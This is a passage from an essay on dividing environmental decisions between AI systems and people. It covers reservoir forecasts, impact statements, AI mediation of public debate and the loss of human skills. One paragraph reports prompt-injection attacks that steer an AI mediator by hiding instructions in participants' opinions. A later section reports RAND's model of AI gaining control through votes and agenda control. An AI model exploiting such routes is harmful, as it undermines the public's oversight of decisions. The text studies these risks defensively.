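Reservoir operators often have to decide whether to release water before a storm, and either choice is hard to reverse. If they release it and the storm never arrives, they have lost water the valley may need in August. If they keep it and the storm arrives, the reservoir may have no room for the flood.

A reservoir managed by the calendar can release water that is needed later, as happened at Lake Mendocino in northern California. The rules required the US Army Corps of Engineers to keep part of the reservoir empty each winter, so when a large storm filled some of that space in December 2012, the operators released the water. A severe drought followed, and the lake shrank badly. A research programme then developed forecast-informed operation, which lets operators hold extra water when no large storm is expected.

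The model runs many possible inflows for the next 15 days and counts how often the lake would rise too high. If the lake passes the danger level in four of 40 runs, the risk is 10%. If the authority tolerates 5%, the model recommends releasing enough water that the lake passes that level in only two. The operators review the recommendation and decide on the release. The forecasts can't show whether 5% is the right limit. People in a town below the dam might want 1%, and farmers who depend on the stored water might accept 8%.

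In the dry winter of 2020, a trial of the method left the lake with about 19% more water than the old rules would have. The trial covered only one reservoir over a few winters, so it may not have included the rare but expensive failure, a big storm that the forecasts miss. The forecasts also came mainly from conventional weather and river models, so the trial is better evidence about dividing work between a model and its operators than about machine learning.

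Machine learning can improve the forecasts that go into such a system. Google's flood model was trained on rainfall and flow records from several thousand river gauges. In 2024, Google researchers reported that, for extreme floods on rivers without gauges, the model's five-day-ahead warnings were at least as reliable as a leading global system's same-day warnings. A model like this would still have trouble on a river where the flow depends on an upstream operator's short-term decisions. Adding the operator's plans to the data would help if the operator shared them.

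The operators' role could shrink as forecasts improve, because they will have less reason to adjust a recommended release. Releases will then depend more on the risk tolerance.

### Drafting environmental impact statements

In the United States, a federal agency must study the effects of a major project, such as a mine or a pipeline, before approving it. The agency publishes the study as an environmental impact statement, which compares the proposal with alternatives and with doing nothing. The statement involves much of the same work as the middle steps of a structured decision.

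A presidential memorandum of April 2025 told agencies to make more use of technology in environmental reviews, and the White House Council on Environmental Quality published a plan for doing so in May. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, part of the Department of Energy, has been building PermitAI, a set of tools that search past reviews and public comments, sort the comments and help staff with drafting. Agency staff are meant to check the output, and an official still signs the decision.

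There is less published evidence on how well this works than there is for methane or patrols. The laboratory tested several language models on questions about past impact statements. The models did better when software first retrieved the relevant passages than when they received the whole document, and better on yes-or-no questions than on problem-solving questions. Models have improved a great deal since then. The test was also easier than the real task because it asked about what a document contained, and the most serious fault in an impact statement is usually an omission, such as a spring that no survey recorded.

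When AI sorts public comments by theme, it can miss rare but important information. Suppose 10,000 people write to an agency about a mine, and AI groups their letters under 30 themes. Nearly all the letters about noise repeat one another, so summarising them loses little. But one rancher writes that the creek beside the proposed waste heap disappears underground in summer. That letter fits none of the themes, and it may matter more than the other 9,999. A sensible division of labour would have the AI summarise the large groups and a hydrologist read every letter it couldn't place.

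Drafting gives AI more influence than searching or sorting, because the draft shapes which options officials consider. A model that drafts a list of alternatives from old documents will tend to repeat those that agencies considered before. A missing alternative, such as a smaller mine, is harder for an official to notice than a wrong number is to correct, because noticing it requires thinking through the options afresh.

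Officials also have less time to think. In April 2025, the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures under which it aims to complete impact statements for some energy projects in about 28 days, instead of the years they had typically taken. In May, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about the scope and detail of these statements. Neither change concerned AI, but AI can produce a long, fluent document within the shorter deadline, while agency staff have less time to find its mistakes and outside challengers get less help from the courts.

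### Four rules, and the evidence for them

These cases support four rules for designing a partnership, though not equally well.

| Rule | Where it is in use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automate detection before choice | Methane alerts, patrol planning | Field results show that the detection works |
| Match review to how irreversible the action is | A third analyst before a methane notification | Recommended; no case compared it with equal review for everything |
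| Record overrides and misses | Methane alerts | Partly tested |
| Keep a way to stop | Reservoirs and other machinery | Recommended by engineers; depends on a safe state to stop in |

The first rule has the best support. People can check detection results, so the methane team could count its false alarms and the patrol team could run a blind test. That also makes detection the easiest part to improve. Nobody tried automating the choice, so the cases don't show that it would have gone badly. The argument for keeping the choice with people rests mostly on authority and responsibility, as it did for the river.

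How much review an action needs should depend more on how hard it is to reverse than on how confident the AI is. A system may be 99% sure of a plan to drain a wetland, but if it is wrong, the damage would be permanent. Money and time for review are limited, and requiring two signatures for every action would use them up on routine cases. A river authority could let its gates move automatically within agreed limits, require one engineer's approval for a release outside them, and consult the council before anyone builds a canal.

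Recording overrides means keeping the AI's advice, what the person did instead, why, and what happened next. Without the outcome, an authority can learn how often its staff disagree with the AI but not whether they are right to. The methane system keeps a version of this record, and its builders tested whether training on more verified examples helps. On images from the German EnMAP satellite, networks also trained on plumes from that satellite raised an average of 1,951 false alarms, compared with 2,514 without that training, and found the same number of plumes. The results varied so much between training runs that the improvement could be due to chance.

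Records of engineers overriding the AI can be a misleading guide to what its goals should be. If engineers keep releasing more water to the wetland than the AI recommends, retraining the AI to copy them would settle a disagreement about values without anyone discussing it. The council should see the pattern of overrides before the software team does.

The rule that people need a way to stop the system may be the hardest to follow, although it sounds the simplest. UNEP can stop sending alerts at any moment, and leaks then go unreported for a while. A dam has no such safe way to stop, because closed gates can be as dangerous as open ones. The designers of its control system therefore have to choose a fallback in advance, such as the old rule book, and operators have to practise using it. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a US aviation design standard, recommends that an automated system keep its users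 informed of its mode and intent and warn them when it fails or degrades. Aviation has long experience with such warnings, but environmental planning does not yet.

### What review costs, and when to act without it

Human review takes time, and leaks and floods need a fast response. At the end of the eleven months that Růžička and colleagues describe, 112,778 AI alerts were still waiting for an analyst. If two people each spent two minutes on every alert, clearing the backlog would take about 7,500 hours of work, or roughly four years for one full-time person. If real plumes were as common in the backlog as among the alerts already reviewed, it would contain about 10,000 of them, though the number could be much lower if analysts had looked at the most promising scenes first. Even the smallest leak that satellites can detect releases 2.4 tonnes of methane a day.

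Removing the analysts would not solve this at the present error rate. About ten of every eleven alerts would be false, and contacts, who answer only 13% of carefully checked alerts, would probably answer even fewer unchecked ones. But UNEP could send an automatic "possible leak" message when the AI's score is very high and the site has leaked before, and have its analysts check new places and doubtful images. If the alarm were false, the operator would have to make a phone call and perhaps drive to the site. Růžička and colleagues propose something similar, with different detection thresholds near known sources.

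Automatic action is sometimes justified even when mistakes would have serious consequences. The Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam has two enormous gates that can close the main shipping channel to the sea. A computer uses water-level forecasts to decide when to close them, and a crew stands by. The designers gave the decision to the computer because they thought tired people in a storm would be more likely to get it wrong. In December 2023, the computer closed the barrier because of high water for the first time since the barrier opened in 1997.

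The software that closes Rotterdam's flood gates is conventional and does not learn, but the reasons for trusting it would apply to AI too. Closing the gates is a tame problem. Nearly everyone agrees that Rotterdam should not flood, the water level is easy to measure, and there is little time for discussion. Engineers can test the gates in calm weather, and the gates open again when the storm has passed.

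Dividing the river's water between farms and a wetland meets almost none of these conditions. Even at Rotterdam, the computer acts on a threshold that people chose, a forecast water level three metres above the normal Dutch reference level. A higher threshold would interrupt shipping less often but leave the city at more risk of flooding, and the Dutch government has to answer for that choice.

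## Using AI in public deliberation over contested goals

People chose the water level at which Rotterdam's gates close, and people in the river valley would have to choose how much water the wetland gets in a dry year. Public debate can settle such rules. In the early 2000s, the US system for allocating donated kidneys considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant was likely to add. Critics doubted that it treated older patients fairly or gave enough weight to medical urgency. After 20 years and many rounds of public consultation, the system's designers adopted a ten-variable formula that doctors and patient groups widely praised. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) tell this story in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* because they hope AI can help people reach such decisions sooner.

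### Rittel's map of an argument

Rittel had proposed a tool for these debates before he published the ten properties of wicked problems. In 1970, he and Werner Kunz described the Issue-Based Information System, or IBIS, which records a dispute as a network of questions, answers and arguments. An issue is a question that needs an answer. A position, which later versions call an idea, is one possible answer, and arguments support or oppose it. Part of a map for the river might contain these entries:

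| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Issue | How should the valley share water in a dry year? |
| Position | Cut the farmers' share by a fifth |
| Argument for | The reeds would survive a second dry year |
| Argument against | The smallest farms would fail first |
| Reply to that argument | The city could pay small farms to leave fields dry |
| New issue | How much should the city pay? |

The map doesn't determine a winner. Its format suits wicked problems because anyone can add an issue at any time, so the parties can start without agreeing on what the problem is.

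Most early users of such maps sat in one room while a trained facilitator drew the map, and the online versions had only about ten participants per task. Klein's *The MIT Collaboratorium* (2007) describes a website designed to let far larger groups use IBIS to discuss climate change. Each point appears only once, so repeating it gains nothing. People who disagree with a point must add a counter-argument rather than rewrite the original to weaken it. Editors keep the map tidy, and users vote on the ideas. In Klein's invented example, a visitor looks up a plan to add iron to the oceans to grow more marine life, which would absorb carbon dioxide. She finds the arguments against it and compares it with planting trees and farming without ploughing.

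There is some evidence that this structure improves behaviour. Klein and Majdoubi (2024) found that the structure halved the number of highly toxic posts compared with unstructured discussion. They explain that people in a large open forum use extreme language to get noticed, and that a map with one place for each point removes this incentive.

The main weakness of argument maps is that writing a well-formed argument takes time and skill, while most of the benefit goes to people who read it later. AI can now do much of the work of sorting contributions. In *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* (2023), Hadfi, Okuhara and colleagues had 240 Afghans discuss the fall of Kabul in groups of four, some with an AI agent and some without. The agent classified each post as an issue, an idea or an argument and replied with a prompt, such as asking someone to support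 an idea with an argument. With the agent, both men and women put forward more ideas and showed less inhibition, particularly women who interacted only with other women or with the agent.

More ideas are not necessarily better ones, and all the participants were educated English speakers in their twenties. In mixed groups, the agent responded more warmly to women's posts, and the researchers did not tell participants beforehand that it was a machine. Responding more warmly to women may be a reasonable way to offset men's dominance of a debate, but a river authority that did the same in secret would deserve to lose the farmers' trust.

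### The Habermas Machine

An IBIS map shows a group where its members disagree. The Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind, drafts a statement that the members might all accept. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who reason together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. A discussion of one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
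2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The participants then rank the leading candidates themselves.
5. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
6. The machine drafts and ranks revised statements, the participants vote again, and they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

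The voting rule matters as much as the drafting. Suppose five people in the valley have these predicted rankings:

| | Two ecologists | Two farmers | One city resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | Cut the farms' share | Keep the present shares | Pay farmers to use less |
| **Second** | Pay farmers to use less | Pay farmers to use less | Cut the farms' share |
| **Third** | Keep the present shares | Cut the farms' share | Keep the present shares |

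The machine's rule selects the statement about paying farmers because it beats each of the others by three to two in a direct comparison. If only first choices counted, it would come last, with one vote. Other rules would give other results. Researchers tried several in an earlier version of the machine, including one that considered only the person who disliked a statement most.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the AI mediator with 5,734 adults in the UK, usually in groups of about five. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, who could earn a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. The others preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time.

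This is a modest win over mediators who had some training but were not professionals. The comparison also left out the critique stage. The machine wrote longer statements, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the team adjusted for length. The machine's speed may be more useful than its margin, since it produced a statement in seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

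The critiques helped. In three sets of experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether participants simply liked a statement more after working on it, the team also tested revisions that ignored the critiques. Groups ranked these lower than revisions that used them.

The team measured agreement as the gap in percentage points between the two sides of a question, so a group that split 80 to 20 scored 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one member switching to the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of experiments, the share of groups in complete agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

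Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not move closer together, so the mediation seems to have made a difference. It may not have mattered that the mediator was a machine, since an exploratory analysis found a similar shift in discussions where the human's statement won.

The machine mediator's wording did not favour the majority. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and a text analysis gave their opinions a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But a minority can gain space in the statement and still lose supporters. People's opinions moved more towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

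The team reproduced the main results in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people who reflected the UK population. Climate change was one of its nine topics. Support for reaching net zero emissions rose from 75% to 80%, though the evidence for this shift was marginal, and views on Brexit did not change. The climate question was also much easier than most environmental disputes, because a large majority already agreed and nobody had to decide where to put wind turbines. The assembly heard no expert testimony, which is normally part of a real citizens' assembly.

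People may also decline to take part if AI is involved. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of it. AI might attract others by making official language easier to read. In a project that Sharoff describes, 92% to 96% of the sentences in a sample of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying for readers such as migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities.

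### When agreement hides a conflict

Everyone in the valley might endorse a statement that they should share water fairly, protect the wetland and support farming, but that statement would not help anyone set a quota. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe objects that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to reason for themselves. Volpe adds that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus.

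Defenders can reply that participants rate and criticise the statement and can refuse to endorse it. Tessler and colleagues also point out that a group statement can record several opinions, and that people may accept it as a fair account of an unresolved dispute.

The reply is a good answer to the charge that the machine forces people to agree. It is weaker evidence that they really agree, because people can sincerely endorse a vague sentence that each reads differently. Participants in the experiments also ranked only statements the machine had drafted, so one of these won even if somebody disliked them all.

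A facilitator could test an agreement by applying it to a specific case. If the residents have endorsed "fair shares", each could write down what percentage of the water the farms should get when the river carries half its usual flow. If the answers range from 20% to 70%, the residents still have to settle the dispute, even though they agreed on the phrase. The authority could also publish the number of people who rejected the statement and let them add a dissent, as judges do.

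Hidden conflict becomes a greater danger in larger groups. Tessler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that seeking endorsement from thousands of people could produce short, bland statements. For 1,000 residents, they suggest 100 online tables of ten people. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage, which would make the process easier to check, but merging in stages could remove a minority's view early on. If 100 smallholders sat one to a table, each would be alone among nine others and their shared concern might not survive the first round, so seating some of them together would help.

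General chatbots may represent minority views less fairly than the Habermas Machine, which was trained for the task. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research by Zhu and colleagues in which AI summaries systematically under-represented minority views and changed with the order of the contributions. A council that pasted 1,000 letters into a general chatbot could not assume it would match the results of the 2024 experiments.

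Even a good statement may not build the trust that people need to carry out an agreement. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to each other. This matters little when people only need to agree on a text, but farmers and ecologists will have to share the river for decades. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, recommends using AI to strengthen relationships between the people deliberating. In the valley, the machine could draft a statement before a public meeting, and residents could spend the meeting arguing about it face to face.

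### Simulated stakeholders

Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, take almost the opposite approach to the Habermas Machine. Their system simulates the people in a dispute, and it treats a lasting disagreement as a result worth reporting. It works in three main steps:

1. A language model lists the groups that a policy would affect and creates a simulated stakeholder for each, with a background and a set of values. Users can also specify these themselves.
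2. The stakeholders make proposals and object to each other's. Each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and it counts as conceded if nobody answers it. The program records the exchanges as a graph, much like an IBIS map.
3. The program assesses each proposal under several value systems, one of which uses the UN Sustainable Development Goals.

If the positions remain apart, the report sets out the reasons for each and what is at stake. A council could learn more from this than from a bland consensus. But the paper describes a design and includes no trial with policymakers, so it does not show that the reports improve their decisions. The result also depends on the first step, because a group missing from the list cannot speak later. A model might list the farmers, the city and the ecologists but omit the people who fish for eels at the river's mouth.

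A simulation from Chile shows why agreement among simulated people needs careful interpretation. *Who Speaks for the Water?* (Lillo-Saavedra, Salgado-Vargas et al., 2026) modelled a dispute over a proposed reservoir in the Longaví River basin. The agents represented small farmers, larger producers, canal presidents, a forestry company and the state water agency. They were based on nine interviews, a survey of 293 water users, and 456 press articles and official documents. Two of the four scenarios added the basin's water users' organisation and an environmental group. Each month, pairs of agents exchanged arguments, and a separate module assessed whether the listener's opinion had shifted.

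In the smaller scenarios, 42 agents began in favour of the reservoir, 41 against and 22 neutral. In all four scenarios, every agent came to oppose it within 7 to 14 simulated months. Exchanges among small farmers produced 77% to 79% of the changes of opinion. Official bodies persuaded no one directly, but their involvement activated existing distrust, which sped up the shift to opposition.

The point about distrust is plausible and useful, since the fieldwork had found little trust in the state agency. The unanimity is much harder to believe, because it would include the forestry company, which began in favour. The model's design may have contributed to it, since all the agents received the same summary of the debate each month and changed their opinions only in response to each other's messages. A real company would also consider what the reservoir was worth to it. The survey is better evidence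 of what the water users want, and the simulation is more useful for suggesting what to ask them next.

Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, recommends using simulations to explore possibilities rather than predict the outcome. If ten runs end in opposition and ten in compromise, a planner should ask which conditions made the difference. Someone looking for a prediction would see only an unreliable model. *Agora* (2026) offers another use that does not replace the public. People practise finding consensus with AI personas based on real people's voices.

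Simulated stakeholders can therefore help people prepare for a consultation but should not replace it. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say the same of their system, partly because its agents carry the biases of the underlying language models. Bias could become a weaker objection, however. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used AI to predict Brazilians' choices between policies, and it did better than assuming that people always back their own side's candidate. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion takes so much time.

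Using an AI representative is a form of delegation when its owner instructs it, checks it and can overrule it. When an authority invents a simulated farmer, no farmer has delegated anything to it, because none has authorised it. Even if the authority predicted every farmer's answer correctly, it would have decided without asking them, and under the legitimacy argument they are entitled to take part in the decision. Farmers might also have changed their minds during a discussion. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion in about 30% of discussions.

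### Missing options, settled words and planted instructions

AI can also narrow a debate before it starts. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 language models for the best or most promising answer to climate change. They asked each model 64 versions of the question, 50 times each, and sorted the 92,800 answers into 48 topics. They then compared raw models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to be helpful assistants.

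The further training greatly increased mentions of renewable energy and reduced mentions of social and political change and of alternative economic systems. For the larger assistant models, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times those for the raw models. For example, if a raw model mentioned it in 10% of answers, a 45-fold increase in the odds would raise that to about 83%.

The study probably overstates the narrowing, because many of its questions asked for a single best solution in one sentence. A model that gives the same sensible answer each time is doing what the user asked. The newer commercial models in the study were also small, cheap versions. Still, the pattern is a problem for anyone who uses AI to draw up options. In the valley, a model might keep suggesting drip irrigation and canal repairs and never mention changing who holds the water rights.

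Asking the models to brainstorm first helped a little, and a model trained specifically on climate questions kept more of the original variety. A simpler precaution is to collect the residents' ideas before showing them a model's. Peter and colleagues don't recommend variety for its own sake, since some of the ideas that training removes are harmful, but this doesn't settle who decides which ideas are valuable.

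When a word has several legitimate meanings, a model can also pick one and bypass the debate through which people would normally settle it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this ambiguity collapse. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book.

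Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe two harms that could affect the valley. In "deliberative closure", people stop thinking about what a word should mean because they already have an answer. In "coalition fracture", defining a term precisely breaks up an alliance that depended on its vagueness. For example, farmers who want reliable water and ecologists who want reeds might both support a "healthy river". If an AI system defines a healthy river as 60 hectares of reeds, the farmers may leave the talks. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often these harms occur.

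This is the reverse of bland consensus, in which a loose phrase hides a conflict that people need to face. Sometimes the valley's residents must replace a word like "healthy" with a number, because they need one to set a sluice gate. An AI system could list the possible meanings and show what each would require, and the residents could decide when to choose between them.

A participant can also try to manipulate an AI mediator by hiding instructions in what looks like an ordinary opinion. In a thesis using data from a 2023 UK deliberation, Gudiño-Rosero found that such attacks can amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the consensus. Gudiño-Rosero also tested defences that combine detecting planted instructions, training the model to resist them and converting opinions into a structured form.

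Better defences should reduce this risk, but residents would still need a way to check the result. The authority could remove names from the submissions and publish them alongside the final statement. Few people would read 1,000 of them, so a small panel of residents could take a random sample and check whether the statement treats those opinions fairly.

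## How a partnership can turn into outsourcing

A river council that keeps the final vote is formally in a partnership with AI systems. It can still lose control if AI systems gain votes, if it sees only the plans that an AI system has selected, or if nobody on its staff can judge those plans any longer. The council could reach full outsourcing without ever choosing it, through a series of small changes that each seemed sensible at the time.

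### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure this drift using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Their central idea is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. Such a coalition is minimal if it needs every one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

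Suppose the valley's council has five seats and decides by majority. Any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all human. The council then gives two of the seats to AI systems, perhaps to speak for the wetland and for future residents. There are still ten minimal coalitions of three members each, but their composition changes:

| Minimal coalition | Five people | Three people, two AI systems |
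|---|---|---|
| Three people | 10 | 1 |
| Two people and one AI system | 0 | 6 |
| One person and two AI systems | 0 | 3 |

On a panel of three people and two AI systems, people still hold most of the seats. But if the AI systems always vote alike, as they might if they run on the same model, the people can outvote them only by being unanimous. If each person voted independently and was equally likely to vote either way, the AI systems would be on the winning side seven times out of eight. Each person's chance of casting the deciding vote would be 25%, compared with 37.5% if all five members voted independently.

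Two farmers who always voted together would have the same power, so the arithmetic isn't unique to AI. But residents can vote the farmers out, and the farmers don't also sit on every other river council in the country, as a popular AI model might.

Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement. Another is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people hold deciding roles. If the council automated its routine work and shrank to three people, two of them could settle everything that was left. The remaining pathway is agenda control, in which AI shapes which alternatives reach the people who decide. It can work even when every voter is human, as in this invented case:

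| | Two members | Two members | One member |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First choice** | Canal repairs | Lower quotas | Winter flooding |
| **Second choice** | Lower quotas | Winter flooding | Canal repairs |
| **Third choice** | Winter flooding | Canal repairs | Lower quotas |

Canal repairs beat lower quotas by three votes to two, lower quotas beat winter flooding by four to one, and winter flooding beats canal repairs by three to two. An AI system that shortlists two plans for the vote can therefore make any of the three win by choosing which one to leave out. All ten minimal coalitions would still be human, so the council could not detect this influence by counting seats alone. It would also need a record of which plans the system dropped and why.

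In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three pathways because people never learn about the options they weren't shown. It could happen without anyone intending to manipulate, since language models tend to suggest the same few answers to climate change.

The model also has a formal end state, a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. One AI system could form it, but so could one human ruler or a fixed group who must all agree. The end state therefore describes how concentrated power is, but whether people still hold that power depends on who is in the coalition. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse a transfer of power to AI. The AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions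 would be costly and complex. An ordinary water authority is far from facing the first problem but could easily face the other two.

### A model of skill and delegation

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how people might lose the skills they would need. Two equations describe changes over time in human skill (H) and the share of work delegated to AI (D), each measured from 0 to 1.

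Change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Change in D = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

The first part of the skill equation is learning. People learn only from the work they still do, and they learn faster if they already know something but slow down as they approach mastery. Because of the small constant ε, they can relearn a skill from nothing. The second part is forgetting, which increases with delegation. In the delegation equation, K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when their colleagues delegate. The other Greek letters set the speed of learning (α), forgetting (β), adoption (γ) and peer pressure (δ).

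With the paper's baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, ε = 0.01), hydrologists with a skill of 0.8 stay at that level if they delegate about a quarter of their work. If they delegate half, their skill declines and the gap between them and the AI widens, which gives them a reason to delegate more.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with AI of different capabilities:

| AI capability (K) | Average skill at the end |
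|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Skill falls most steeply when K is about 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. Under other settings, the threshold lies between about 0.82 and 0.92. They estimate K for real systems by dividing an AI's scores on four professional tests by experts' scores. By this measure, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023.

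The calibration gives the threshold little support. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate in each of four fields (education, endoscopy, navigation and aviation) from a single figure, which almost any declining curve could fit. In the education study, exam scores were 17% lower after four sessions with AI, which gives a rate of −ln(0.83)/4, or 0.047 per session. Some of the figures are also rough. For example, the team counted 38% of pilots failing a test of situational awareness as a 38% loss of skill.

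Park and colleagues also fitted the skill equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, and three parameters accounted for about 95% of the variation. But internet use was their proxy for delegation, and scores also changed for other reasons, such as the pandemic. They acknowledge that this does not test whether skill collapses suddenly at a threshold, and they describe the threshold as a hypothesis.

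Their claim that the loss is practically irreversible is weaker still. They write that a society would need centuries of practice to recover from a decade of delegation. According to their supplement, people who start from zero skill with the AI switched off need about 2,000 time steps to regain half of full skill. Solving the equation with the same values gives about 92 steps, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Under full delegation, skill takes longer than that, about 146 steps, to fall from 0.8 to 0.01.

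In this model, skill stays low mainly because people keep delegating to an AI that is better than they are. The valley's hydrologists might need only a few years to relearn their work, but the authority would have to accept worse forecasts in the meantime, which it would be very reluctant to do during a drought.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model in which AI can improve people's thinking as well as weaken it. The paper describes irreversible decline as a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question.

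### When accurate advice weakens shared knowledge

A community can also lose knowledge that no single expert holds. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, such as how groundwater feeds the river, from knowledge of a particular case, such as how much water one orchard needs this week. Good decisions require both. A farmer who digs a pit to check the soil learns about the orchard and adds a little to what people in the valley know about its groundwater. If an AI system tells the farmer exactly how much to irrigate, the farmer has less reason to dig.

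In their model, general knowledge X is the precision of the community's shared estimate of something that keeps changing. It develops as follows:

X(new) = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + E))

E is the information that everyone's efforts add, and Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods. Suppose X is 4, E is 4 and Σ² is 0.125. Effort raises the precision, X, to 8, and changes in the river bring it back to 4, so knowledge is stable. If AI advice halves the effort, X falls to about 3.4 in the next period and would eventually settle near 3.1 if effort stayed at that level. But X may fall further, because when people understand the river less well, they gain less from studying an orchard and make even less effort.

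Whether general knowledge collapses completely depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Collapse can become self-sustaining only if a 1% drop in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than 4%, which is a demanding condition. If that condition holds, collapse becomes inevitable above a certain level of AI accuracy. If people respond less strongly, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but it settles at a lower level instead of disappearing.

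As AI becomes more accurate, welfare can rise at first because people get better advice. Beyond some point, however, the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the gain. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary of the research, calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot".

The main model assumes that AI adds no general knowledge of its own. This assumption already looks wrong for mathematics, where AI has settled famous open problems. It is more plausible for knowledge about a river, which depends on new measurements in wells and fields, though cheap sensors could supply many of them. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that generates its own data. Some general knowledge then remains even in the worst case, but the main results still hold unless such data can fully replace human learning.

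They find that sharing what people learn always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, so a river authority could publish well readings and farmers' observations. They also show that deliberately making AI advice less precise can preserve people's reasons to learn. The authority would find this much harder to defend to a farmer who lost a crop because of a deliberately imprecise forecast.

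### Evidence that people lose skills

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which AI highlights possible growths on a screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared 1,443 procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

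A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
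| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors appear to have kept part of their gain, but the three who had found polyps least often at the start did few procedures in the last phase. The gain disappeared once the team adjusted for differences between doctors. The trial doesn't rule out deskilling either, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later performed better.

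Randomised experiments give clearer results, though over shorter periods. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of nearly 1,000 school students, which is the source of Park and colleagues' figure for education. Students with an unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group in practice and 17% lower in a later exam without AI. An AI tutor designed to make students work through the problems raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower exam scores.

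*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports similar losses in experiments with 1,222 people who solved arithmetic or reading problems. Those who lost access to AI did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that later skill depended more on how much people kept reasoning on their own than on how often they asked the AI for help.

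None of these studies tested people who manage rivers, fisheries or forests. Pilots may be the closest comparison, because they too must occasionally take over in an emergency. According to research cited by Margondai and colleagues, automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to follow the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A river engineer might remember how to open a gate but be slower to see that the forecast is wrong. Environmental managers could take longer than pilots to notice that their skills have declined, because the effects of a bad water plan may take years to appear.

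### Is the loss harmful?

People have lost many skills to machines without much regret. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, for example, and bridges are no worse as a result. Margondai and colleagues contrast recent signs of deskilling with a large body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite.

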